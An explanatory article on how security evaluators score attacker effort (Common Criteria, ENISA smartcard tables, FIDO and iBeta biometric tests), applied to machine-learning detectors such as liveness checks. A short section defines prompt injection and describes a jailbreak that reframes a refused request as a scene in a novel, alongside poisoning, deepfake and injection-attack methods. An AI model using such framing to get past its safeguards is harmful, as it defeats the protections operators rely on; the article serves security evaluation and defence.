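# Attacker cost in machine-learning security: how attack potential is measured and compared

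## What is attack potential, and why measure an attacker's effort?

Attack potential measures the effort needed to break the security of a computer product. Testing laboratories calculate it from the time an attack takes, the attackers' skill, the knowledge of the product and access to it that they need, and the equipment they use. The measure comes from the certification of conventional products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators have since applied it to machine-learning systems, which learn their tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

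A hypothetical example shows what the measure adds. A bank lets customers open accounts through a phone app. To keep out impostors, the app films the customer's face and runs a liveness check, a model that classifies the face as live or fake. Like a deepfake detector or a malware classifier, this model is a detector, meaning that it sorts inputs into genuine ones and attacks. Suppose two attacks get past it. In the first, someone with no technical training holds up a printed photograph after an hour of trial and error. In the second, a team of specialists studies the app for eight months and writes software that generates fake faces tailored to this detector. In testing, each attack succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts.

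The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 90% for both, but the two weaknesses are not equally serious for the bank. Anyone with a printer can use the photograph. Very few teams could do the specialists' work, and they would need a reason to spend eight months on this bank. The success rate leaves out most of that effort because it counts only from the first recorded attempt, when the specialists have already done nearly all their work.

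Let F be the hours of preparation, c the hours each attempt takes and p the success rate. If attempts are independent and the bank allows any number of them, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected effort up to the first success is F + c/p. This effort depends on the success rate, but also on the preparation and the time per attempt. If the photograph worked only one time in ten and each attempt took two minutes, the impostor would need ten attempts on average, or twenty minutes on top of the hour of preparation. The specialists, still at 90%, would still need their eight months. Ranking the attacks by success rate would put the specialists well ahead, even though the photograph takes far less effort. A limit on attempts changes the calculation, because an app that locks after three failures would let the weaker photograph through only about 27% of the time.

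The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for testing the security of information technology, defines attack potential as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability" in a target of evaluation ("the target"), which is the product or system under test. In the bank's case, the target might be the whole app, with the detector as one component. The standard's manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), lists five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the target and how many copies of it the attack uses up. The factors can partly replace one another. For example, expertise or better tools may reduce the time an attacker needs. The manual's bands for elapsed time run from less than one day to more than six months, with the photograph and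 the specialists' software at opposite ends.

A high score means that few people could carry out the attack, so if the damage is the same, a low score means an easier attack and a more serious weakness. This is easy to get backwards. The evaluator judges a product by the minimum attack potential an attacker would need, so the developer wants even the easiest successful attack to score as high as possible. As long as the photograph works, the difficulty of the eight-month attack does not protect the bank.

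### Attack classes

An attack class is a group of attacks that get into the system the same way. The US standards agency NIST (2025) first divides attacks on machine learning by whether they happen during the model's training or once it is in use.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the model learns something false. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, illustrate this with a model that reads traffic signs. After poisoning, the model misreads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so the usual tests don't detect the poisoning.

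In evasion, the attacker changes the input rather than the model. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until the filter lets it through. Researchers have also fooled image classifiers with changes to a picture that a person may not notice. Model extraction also works on a finished model, but the attacker wants the model itself and learns how it works by sending it queries and studying the answers.

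Two classes of attack are specific to biometric systems, which recognise people by face, fingerprint or voice. A presentation attack shows a fake to the sensor, such as a printed photograph. An injection attack feeds false data into the system behind the sensor, for example by splicing a recording into a camera's cable. Prompt injection, which NIST lists among the attacks on generative models, is different. The attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will read.

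A jailbreak gets a chatbot to give help that its safeguards should block. For example, a user whose request is refused might present it as a scene in a novel and get an answer. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most requests in a domain.

These classes require different kinds of access. A poisoner needs some control over the training data, someone extracting a model may need only an ordinary account, and a presentation attacker has to put an object in front of a sensor. An hour of work is therefore not quite equivalent across classes, which makes them awkward to compare.

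### What the attacker knows

Knowledge of the system can save an attacker a lot of work. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, which for NIST includes the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, but knows little or nothing else. Grey-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the learned parameters. Researchers use white-box attacks to test how a system performs in the worst case. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they rely on interfaces open to any normal user.

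When a detector protects another model, whether the attacker knows about the detector is a separate question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tests defences against three kinds of adversary. The defences use a detector to screen an image classifier's inputs for tampering.

- A zero-knowledge adversary prepares his images against the classifier alone and is unaware that a detector is in place.
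- A limited-knowledge adversary knows which detection scheme is in use and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detector's parameters as well and tries to fool both models at once.

Ranking all of these on a single scale, from zero-knowledge through black-box to white-box, hides the difference between knowing the model and knowing its defences. A zero-knowledge adversary may have white-box access to the classifier, knowing its every parameter, and still not know that a detector exists. (The term is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.) The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) therefore uses two scales, one for knowledge of the model under attack and one for knowledge of the detection method. In the bank's case, an impostor who holds up a photograph without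 suspecting a liveness check is making a zero-knowledge attack. If he sees the app reject the photograph and tries other props until one works, he is using black-box access.

Obtaining knowledge of a target also takes effort, and labels such as "white-box" don't show how much. The Common Criteria manual grades information about a target by how closely its developer guards it, from public material on the internet up to details that only a few individuals know. An attacker can get white-box access to a published model by downloading it, but might need a burglary or a bribe to get the same access to a bank's private detector. Two white-box attacks can therefore have very different attack potential. Researchers who give themselves full access in a laboratory learn what an attacker could do with that access, but not how hard it would be to get.

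An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. NIST treats adaptive attacks as a case of white-box attack in which the analyst explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences. But an attacker can adapt to a defence with very little access to the system. For example, an impostor who notices that the app asks customers to blink can come back with a video of a blinking face, without knowing how the app works internally.

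A defence can do well against attackers who ignore it but badly against those who study it, so a developer who tests only with zero-knowledge attacks may overrate it. Berghoff and colleagues observed in 2020 that adaptive attackers might get round any single AI-specific defence published by then, and they recommended combining several measures. Adaptive attacks are not necessarily the greatest threat in practice, because attackers can also succeed with little effort and without knowing about the defence. Experiments are needed to determine how often they do.

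### Effort, resources and harm

The effort that an attack requires is a property of the attack, but people often confuse it with the resources that an attacker has. Evaluators add to the confusion by using "attack potential" for both. Under the Common Criteria manual, a developer may describe the attackers that a product should resist as having Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attack potential. The evaluator then works out the minimum attack potential needed for a given attack and compares it with the level the developer described.

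If the attack requires more than the assumed attackers have, the weakness counts as a residual vulnerability, and the product still passes. Suppose the bank fixes its app so that photographs no longer fool it, then asks for an evaluation against attackers of Basic potential. The app can pass even though the specialists' software still succeeds nine times in ten. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), the evaluator need not even test for potential weaknesses that require more than the assumed level. The certificate therefore supports a claim only about attackers up to a stated strength, and a buyer who faces stronger attackers needs further evidence.

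Motivation fits awkwardly into this scheme, because an attack does not take less work when the attacker badly wants it to succeed. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (Idrees, Roudier and Apvrille, 2014) quotes the 2009 edition of the standard, which expressed effort through the adversary's "expertise, resources and motivation". The Common Criteria of 2022 still mention all three, alongside properties of the vulnerability such as the window of opportunity. The evaluators' manual sensibly leaves motivation out of the five factors and discusses it as a clue to how likely an attack is, how valuable the prize is and how much an attacker will spend. In practice, motivation helps a developer decide which attackers to plan for.

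An attacker can also need far fewer resources once someone else has developed the attack. Schneider (2007), in *Schneider on Security*, points out that designing an attack may take very different resources from launching it. If the specialists published their software with instructions, the next impostor might need only an afternoon. Evaluators therefore separate the identification phase, in which an attacker finds an attack and makes it succeed for the first time, from the exploitation phase, in which the attack is repeated in real conditions.

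Attack potential does not measure harm. Idrees and colleagues describe the adversary's profile under headings much like the five factors, but put the consequences of an attack, such as disruption or the disclosure of secrets, in a separate category. Holding a photograph up to a given detector after an hour of preparation has the same attack potential whether the app protects a supermarket loyalty card or a pension. Someone deciding which weakness to repair first therefore also needs to estimate the damage. An attack with a high score may deserve attention before an easy one if it could empty every account at the bank.

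### Origins in product certification

In the early 1990s, European certification developed the practice of grading security by the attacker it can withstand. BSI's *IT security criteria*, a page by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, traces the history from the American "Orange Book" of 1983 to the European criteria, known as ITSEC, in 1991. Under ITSEC, evaluators rated a product's critical security mechanisms as basic, medium or high. A basic mechanism protected against accidental subversion, a medium one protected against attackers with limited opportunities or resources, and a high one could be defeated only by attackers with great expertise, opportunity and resources. The Commission of the European Communities' *Information Technology Security Evaluation Manual (ITSEM)* (1992) set out how to carry out the evaluations. Governments in Europe and North America then merged their criteria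 into the Common Criteria. Version 2.0 appeared in May 1998, and the Common Criteria (1999), published in August, aligned the text with an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. A shared manual for evaluators, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999), came out the same month. Its 2022 successor allows the scores to be adjusted to the type of technology and advises evaluators to seek guidance on this from the authority that oversees their work.

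## How do product certifiers turn time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment into a score?

A Common Criteria evaluator gives an attack points for each of the five factors, with more points for more effort, and adds them up. The product fails if an attack succeeds with a total below a threshold, which depends on how strong an attacker the developer wants the product to resist.

An annex to the 2022 Common Criteria manual lists the points in a general table. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects cross-references in the annex but does not change the points. Evaluators use this table unless the authority overseeing them prescribes another, as the European scheme does for smartcards.

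### The five factors

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to one day 0; up to one week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to one month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (attack not possible) |
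| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The score covers the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds against the target, including any equipment the attacker has to build. If an experiment achieves only part of the attack, such as revealing some bits of a secret key, the evaluator has to work out how an attacker would get the rest and include that effort in the score.

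Elapsed time runs from the first suspicion of a weakness to the completed attack. A full month scores 4 points, and each of the next three months adds 3. The points stop rising after six months, so an attack that takes seven months scores the same as one that takes seven years.

Specialist expertise means general skill, not familiarity with the particular product. A layman has no relevant skill. A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware and knows the techniques for devising new attacks. The level for multiple experts applies only when separate steps of the attack need experts in different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. The number of people doesn't affect the score, so five proficient attackers still score 3 and five experts in the same field score 6.

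The scale for knowledge of the target includes restricted information, which the developer shares with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information, which stays within particular teams at the developer, and critical information, which only a few individuals have. If an attack needs several pieces of information, evaluators assign points for the most closely guarded one. They can also choose values between the levels, so a design that the developer adapted from a public one might score 1 or 2.

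For the window of opportunity, access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and moderate if he needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies. It is difficult if he needs more time or more copies than that. An attacker who can work for months at home and then needs the target for only ten minutes scores high on elapsed time but low on this factor. If the window is "none", the calculation stops, because the attack cannot work in the product's intended surroundings. For example, an attack on a key might take two weeks of access when the owner changes the key every week.

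Standard equipment is anything that attackers can readily get, including simple attack scripts from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. The manual's examples include tools for measuring a chip's power consumption and hundreds of linked PCs. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, made to order or restricted in sale. Very sophisticated software can also count as bespoke.

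The same attack may have several scores, because an attacker can substitute one factor for another. Suppose an expert could develop the attack in a week, for 7 points, while a proficient attacker would need two months, for 10. The lowest score counts, so the evaluator should use 7.

Simple addition is a crude way to combine the factors, and the manual's values are, in its own words, "not mathematically proven". Evaluators may depart from the result if they can justify doing so, for instance because the attack depends on an unlikely coincidence. They may also skip the calculation when the assumed attacker clearly could or could not carry out the attack.

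### From points to pass or fail

The sum places the attack in one of five bands. The band's implications for the product depend on which of the standard's levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the developer chose. The table below applies to the easiest attack that succeeds.

| Points | Attack potential that the attack needs | Strongest attacker the product resists | Levels the product can pass |
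|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

The strongest attacker a product resists is always one level below the attack potential needed to break it. In the manual's example, a developer chose AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to attackers of High potential, and the evaluator found a successful attack worth 21 points. The table's second column, which gives the potential an attack needs, rates this one High. An attacker with High potential can therefore carry it out, and the product fails. It resists attackers only up to Moderate and could have passed at AVA_VAN.4.

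The two attacks on the bank's app fall at opposite ends of the general scale, though biometric evaluators have adapted tables of their own. The photograph took a layman an hour with public information and standard equipment, so it scores 0, or 1 if the evaluator counts access as easy instead of unlimited. An app that accepts the photograph fails at every level. The specialists' eight months score 19 and their expertise at least 6, for a total of at least 25 before the other factors are counted. Their attack would not stop the app from passing even AVA_VAN.5.

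The evaluator lists the possible attack scenarios, analyses each one on paper and tests those that analysis cannot settle. The product fails if even one attack below the threshold succeeds. Two weaknesses that look hard to exploit separately may be easy to exploit together if the first makes the second easier to reach, and the evaluator should then lower the rating.

Developers can use the same tables in advance to choose a level. They score every attack the product must withstand and take the highest sum. If that sum is in the Moderate band, they need AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

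Higher levels also require a more thorough search. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator looks for potential weaknesses mainly in public sources. AVA_VAN.2 adds a study of the product's specification and design, although the product still only has to resist an attacker with Basic attack potential. At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator looks more closely at any parts of the design that seem suspicious, and the top two levels require a planned examination of all the design evidence. From AVA_VAN.3 up, the search should also include particular conference proceedings and university theses, which evaluators are not expected to know at the two lowest levels. A product can therefore pass at a low level because its evaluator never came across an easy but obscure attack.

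Buyers are more likely to see an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which combines vulnerability analysis with requirements on design, testing and documentation. According to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board, EAL1 includes AVA_VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 include AVA_VAN.2, EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5. An EAL4 certificate therefore certifies resistance only to Enhanced-Basic attackers, unless the developer has added a higher level of vulnerability analysis.

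Other industries use the points for different purposes. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe a method for cars that reverses the scale, so an attack with 0 to 9 points gets the highest feasibility rating, 5.

### Residual vulnerabilities

Suppose an evaluator at AVA_VAN.2 finds an attack that scores 12 points. The attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential, but the product has to resist only Basic, so the product passes and the evaluator lists the weakness in the evaluation report as a residual vulnerability. At AVA_VAN.3, the product would fail because of the same attack. For each weakness, exploitable or residual, the evaluator records where the idea came from, which security requirement the attack violates and how many points each factor received.

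Some of these entries describe attacks that nobody has carried out, because evaluators don't have to test a weakness that they judge to be beyond the assumed attacker's abilities. If they overestimate the effort an attack requires, the product passes with a weakness that an ordinary attacker could use.

The report may not list every residual vulnerability either. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks evaluators to report only those in the attack-potential band just above the one tested. At AVA_VAN.2, that means attacks needing Enhanced-Basic potential, but not Moderate or High. Its reasoning is that evaluators seldom recognise much harder attacks as possibilities. This is a sensible way to save work, but a reader can't conclude from a short list that harder attacks don't exist.

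An evaluator can also exclude a weakness because of where the product will be used. If only authorised staff can reach a device, the evaluator may decide that nobody else can tamper with it. A buyer who installs the device in a public corridor can no longer rely on that judgement.

### Scoring a simple software attack

In the manual's worked example, an attacker guesses another user's pass number at a terminal. The number must have at least four digits, all different, and the system forbids runs such as 3456. The evaluator assumes the worst case, a user who chose only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to pick four different digits in order. Excluding the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026.

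The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but it resets its count every five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average he needs to try half of the 5,026 numbers, which takes 2,513 minutes, or about 42 hours.

The 42 hours fall under "up to one week", which scores 1 point. The attacker can be a layman with public information and standard equipment, so those three factors add nothing. The manual gives a total of 1. It describes the access as easy, which would add another point under its own table, so the total is right only if access counts as unlimited. That is reasonable here, because nobody controls who uses the terminals or for how long. The manual also describes a score of 1 as too low to rate as Basic, although its table puts scores from 0 to 9 under Basic. Neither inconsistency changes the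 result, which is a fail at every level.

If the pass number had six different digits, there would be 151,190 permitted numbers, and guessing would take 52 days on average. Elapsed time would then score 7, but with unlimited access the total would also be 7, and the product would still fail. If staff also watched the terminals closely enough to make access difficult, this would add 10 points, more than the two extra digits add. The attack would then score 17, and the product could pass at AVA_VAN.3.

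### How smartcards are scored

Smartcard evaluators want to know how much work it takes to discover an attack, but also how much it takes to repeat the attack once instructions are on the internet. The general table gives one score for both. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a document from the EU's cybersecurity agency, therefore scores the identification phase and the exploitation phase separately and adds the results. (The European Commission had not yet adopted this version when ENISA published it, though it had adopted the previous one in January 2024.)

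The attacker who identifies the attack writes instructions, and a different attacker follows them on another card. The method assumes that the first attacker shares everything. ENISA describes this as the worst case, because rival criminal gangs might keep their discoveries to themselves.

The table below gives the points for identification first and those for exploitation second. An asterisk stands for "not practical".

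| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under one hour 0/0; under one day 1/3; under one week 2/4; under one month 3/6; over one month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; critical+ 9/* |
| Access to the target | fewer than 10 samples 0/0; fewer than 30 1/2; fewer than 100 2/4; more than 100 3/6 |
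| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets (identification only) | public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 |

Time scores more in exploitation than in identification, probably in part because a criminal has to repeat the exploitation on every card but makes the discovery only once. Access is now scored by the number of cards, since an attacker who has bought some can study them for as long as he likes. As a rough guide, equipment priced up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and above that is bespoke. These limits apply to the price of each machine, not the cost of the whole attack. A high-end graphics card, the kind of chip used to train machine-learning models, counts as standard.

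The sum has its own bands:

- 0 to 15 points: no rating
- 16 to 20: the card resists Basic attackers
- 21 to 24: Enhanced-Basic
- 25 to 30: Moderate
- 31 and above: High

These labels describe the attacker that the card resists, while those in the manual's general table describe the effort that the attack needs. A smartcard must therefore score at least 31 points to pass AVA_VAN.5, while other products need 25, and scores from the two tables are not directly comparable.

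A hypothetical attack recovers a card's secret key from its power consumption. An expert develops it in three weeks (3 points for time and 5 for expertise), using documents shared by the card's developer under a non-disclosure agreement (2), fewer than ten cards (0) and specialised measuring equipment (3). This gives 13 points for identification. A proficient attacker with the instructions can then repeat the attack within a day (3 for time and 2 for expertise), again using a few cards (0) and specialised equipment (4), which gives 9 points for exploitation. With a total of 22, the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers, so it could pass at AVA_VAN.3 but not at AVA_VAN.4.

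The second phase, exploitation, scores 0 if the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, because the instructions already contain the key. Sharing one secret across a product line therefore cuts the effort needed to attack it by about half.

Once someone invents an attack technique, others can use it on similar cards with less work. Evaluators therefore count the original development time only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, they rate the technique as existing knowledge, and the score for the same attack falls.

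#### Samples with known secrets

Smartcard laboratories often work with special cards that ordinary attackers would not have. On an open sample, evaluators can run their own test software or switch off some protections. On a sample with known secrets, they know or choose the key, so they can quickly check whether an attack has recovered it. Both kinds of card save a lot of time, but they also make the attack look easier than it would be for an outsider.

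To correct for this, the evaluators calculate the score twice and use the lower result. The first calculation uses the effort they spent and adds points for the special samples, based on how well the developer guards them. The second uses their estimate of the effort the attack would have taken without the samples.

Suppose the expert in the example finished in three weeks only because he had open samples that the developer guards as sensitive. The samples add 5 points to his score of 22, making 27. Without them, he would have needed more than a month and about 20 cards, which raises the 22 to 25. The final score is the lower of the two, 25, and the card could pass at AVA_VAN.4. ENISA expects the two results to be close and asks for further analysis when they are not.

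The rule matters most for attacks that use machine learning. An attacker may train a model on measurements from a card whose key he knows, then use it to read the key of a stolen card. The attack requires a card to train on, but a similar product already on the market, with fewer protections, might serve instead. The developer has to address this possibility, and if such a product is freely available, the special samples receive few or no points.

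#### "Not practical"

Some attacks would take so long, or destroy so many cards, that they would be useless to a criminal. Evaluators mark these "not practical" instead of giving them points, and one such mark is enough to rate the card High against that attack.

Whether an attack takes too long depends on what the attacker gains. A week spent extracting the key from a lost card is wasted if the bank cancels the card within days, but a year's work could be worthwhile if the card holds a key for the whole system. Where a general limit is needed, ENISA suggests three to five years, which is about how long a generation of cards stays in use.

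If the manufacturer plans to build n cards, the limit on the number of cards for identification is n/(1 + (log n)²) or 2,000, whichever is smaller. For exploitation, it is the smaller of n/(1 + (log n)³) and 500. The logarithms are to base 10, so a production run of 20,000 gives limits of 1,025 cards for identification and 248 for exploitation.

The whole attack also counts as not practical if it is not practical without the special samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally declares that cards in use lack the function the evaluators relied on. The rating then depends heavily on the developer's declaration, and the evaluators must reassess the card if he changes it.

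The score comes out of a discussion. The evaluators have to justify the points they assign, the developer can challenge those points, and the certification body decides if the two sides cannot agree.

### What evaluators can find in a fixed time

Evaluators can score only the attacks they think of, and which ones occur to them depends on how long they look and what they know about the product. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months after the vulnerability analysis. Evaluators seldom attack a card for longer than that. They estimate slower attacks by extrapolating from measurements, and a hunch or a lucky success is not enough to support the estimate.

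Many developers want a quicker and cheaper evaluation. The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards), sets out evaluations whose time and workload are fixed in advance. The operator of a certification scheme decides which attackers the products should resist, then chooses the tasks and the number of days to match. France and Germany run such schemes, and their cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI (2022), give a range of 15 to 60 person-days. The laboratory and the certification body agree on the exact figure before work starts. The main document the manufacturer must supply is about ten pages long.

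The scoring changes little. EN 17640 uses the same four attacker levels, from Basic to High, and has its own annex for the calculation. The French scheme took its points from the Common Criteria manual, according to the revision history in ANSSI's *Criteres pour evaluation en vue d'une CSPN* (2024).

The schemes differ in which attacks the evaluators are likely to discover. According to a note in EN 17640, a fixed-time scheme probably cannot deal with attackers of Moderate or High potential, because evaluators would need detailed documentation to keep up with them. At 60 person-days, the time is nearly as long as the three months for a smartcard chip, but it has to cover the whole evaluation, and the evaluators start out knowing much less about the design. The Spanish agency CCN intends its similar scheme, LINCE, for products facing a basic or medium threat and recommends the Common Criteria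 for anything higher.

The names of the levels can also mislead. EN 17640 is meant to serve all three assurance levels of the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high). A product could therefore hold a fixed-time certificate at the "high" assurance level even though its evaluators had little chance of finding attacks that need High attack potential. The standard notes that the two sets of terms have different meanings.

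A laboratory has limited time, so it can miss attacks. If it spends 15 days on the bank's app and the easiest attack it finds scores 16, an attacker needs at most 16 points' worth of effort and may need less. The less time the laboratory has, the more likely it is to miss an easier attack.

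## How are spoofs and deepfakes against biometric systems rated?

An impostor can attack a bank's liveness check with a deepfake video of a customer's face by playing it on a tablet in front of the phone's camera (a presentation attack) or by feeding the file into the app, bypassing the camera (an injection attack). The two attacks take different amounts of work, and laboratories rate them under different standards.

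The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers presentation attacks, which target a biometric system's sensor. Its first part describes nine points where such a system can be attacked, but the series deals only with the sensor. The next point is the connection between the sensor and the software that processes its data. The European standards body CEN published a specification for attacks there, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation.

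### Sorting fakes by effort

A laboratory that tests a liveness check under the Common Criteria can follow ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), whose third part, ISO/IEC 19989-3, covers presentation attacks. Its functional tests measure the detector's error rates, with a minimum number of trials and a maximum error rate. In its vulnerability assessment, evaluators vary the fakes to find one that works and rate the effort it takes. An annex gives examples of how to calculate this rating.

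The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops ways to log in without passwords, runs a simpler scheme. It certifies the biometric parts of login devices such as phones, and services that compare a person's selfie with an identity document. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts fakes into three levels instead of giving them points.

The levels are based on six factors from BEAT, an earlier project that adapted the Common Criteria to biometrics. Five are the usual ones, and the sixth is access to biometric characteristics, or how hard it is to obtain the victim's photograph, fingerprint or voice. The FIDO Alliance leaves out knowledge of the target and access to it, because an attacker can easily buy the same product and needs only public information. It rates the remaining four factors, which are time, expertise, equipment and the source of the biometric data, without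 distinguishing between identification and exploitation.

| Level | Effort | Face | Fingerprint | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | less than a day; layman; standard equipment; biometric data easy to get | printed photograph; photograph on a screen; deepfake made from one photograph with cheap tools | printout of a print left on a surface | recording of any words |
| B | less than seven days; proficient; standard or specialised equipment; data moderately hard to get | video on a screen; paper mask; deepfake made from several images or a video with cheap tools | gelatin or silicone cast | recording of the passphrase; cheap voice synthesiser |
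| C | more than seven days; experts; specialised or bespoke equipment; data difficult to get | silicone or ceramic mask; 3D-printed face; deepfake made with more sophisticated tools | model that reproduces sweat or veins | synthesiser trained on long recordings |

An attack belongs to the highest level that any one of its factors reaches. Suppose a new kind of fake takes a layman ten days to make, with ordinary equipment and a picture from social media. The ten days alone put it in Level C. In the Common Criteria manual's general table, the same work would score 2 points, close to the score of the easiest possible attack. FIDO's laboratories test only Levels A and B, so an attack can fall outside the test because it is difficult in a single respect.

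The FIDO Alliance added deepfakes to Levels A and B in an August 2023 revision. The level of a deepfake made with cheap tools depends on its source material. A video that animates one photograph is in Level A, alongside printed photographs. A video made from several images or from video frames is in Level B, because footage of the victim is harder to find. The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of judgement. For example, the Alliance's overview puts voice mimicry in Level B, but its detailed list puts it in Level C. The Alliance expects to move attacks between levels as knowledge of how to carry them out spreads.

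### How many fakes may get through

For each product, the laboratory chooses six kinds of fake from Level A and eight from Level B. The FIDO Alliance calls each kind a species, which covers everything made by one production method. Photographs printed on two models of printer count as two species. Four of the eight Level B species must be tailored to the product's technology.

The laboratory makes one fake of each species for each of 15 volunteers, or 210 fakes in all. It then presents each fake in ten transactions, which gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total. A transaction ends when the system accepts or rejects the person, and it may include several attempts.

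The limits on accepted fakes depend on the certificate:

- For the lower levels of login device (BioLevels 1 and 1+), the system may accept up to 15% of the transactions for any species, or 22 out of 150.
- For the higher levels (BioLevels 2 and 2+), the limit is 7%, or 10 out of 150.
- For remote identity checks, the 7% limit applies to each species, and the system may accept no more than 4% of all transactions, or 84 out of 2,100.

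A Common Criteria product fails if one sufficiently easy attack works, but a FIDO product can pass even if a printed photograph sometimes fools it. Over repeated tries, at least one success can be fairly likely. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five transactions before it asks for a PIN or another form of login. If each transaction has an independent 7% chance of accepting the fake, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. At 15%, it is about 56%.

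In practice, the transactions may not be independent, because a fake that fools the detector once may well fool it again. The average error rate doesn't show whether this has happened. The laboratory presents each fake ten times, so all ten permitted errors could come from a single fake. A system could accept one volunteer's photograph every time, reject the other 14 volunteers' photographs every time, and still meet the 7% limit.

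The limits have also changed. A January 2018 draft would have allowed acceptance rates of up to 50% for some species, as long as the rate for most species stayed below 20%. The 7% limit was introduced in 2020, and the choice between 15% and 7% in 2021. A FIDO certificate is therefore easier to interpret if the buyer knows its version and level.

The laboratory must send vendors the recipes and materials for the chosen fakes well before the test, so a vendor can tune its detector to them. A pass is therefore better evidence of how the detector performs against the listed fakes than against new ones, even though the laboratory designed some of the listed fakes with the product in mind.

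Buyers may also see a false accept rate, such as one in 10,000. This rate is measured with "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own faces or fingers as someone else's. As the FIDO Alliance points out, it doesn't measure how the system would respond to a deliberate attack. A system with a very low false accept rate could still accept a photograph of the enrolled user.

### What iBeta's Level 3 added

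The testing laboratory iBeta has its own levels for presentation attacks, based on ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers testing. In 2025 it added a third level, at first only for faces. Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post, describes custom-made, hyper-realistic masks that the laboratory sourced from around the world. Artists also made pieces that imitate the movements a liveness check requires.

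Masks like these belong to FIDO's Level C, which FIDO's laboratories don't test. iBeta's testers work under limits on money and time at Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 relaxes both, although some time limit remains. Level 3 testers also adjust the lighting and surroundings to suit the system they are attacking, and assume a well-funded attacker with considerable background knowledge.

This is much closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed set of photographs is. But the post gives no point scores for the masks, so a pass at Level 3 can't be converted into a Common Criteria rating. A pass may also follow earlier failures, because a company can retry twice after failing the preparatory review and once after failing the test.

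### Injection attacks: method and instrument

Injection removes some of the evidence a detector normally uses. According to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), the best liveness checks easily recognise a screen held up to the camera. If the attacker feeds in the video directly, there is no screen to recognise and little or no loss of picture quality, so the detector must find flaws in the face itself. Carta edits both the European specification and the future international standard. He also directs a laboratory that offers these tests, so he has a commercial interest in their adoption.

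An injection attack consists of a method, which gets false data into the system, and an instrument, which is the false data itself. One method uses software that the computer treats as a webcam, and another replaces the real camera's images before they reach the detector. The instrument may be an unaltered recording of the victim, an altered one such as a face swap, or an entirely synthetic face.

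Different defences work against the method and the instrument. An app can make the method harder to use by checking for a virtual camera or encrypting the data from the real one. A machine-learning detector can counter the instrument by looking for unnatural blurring around the eyes or mouth. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the proposal for the international standard, recommends both kinds of defence, so that an attacker has to find a way in and also produce a convincing fake.

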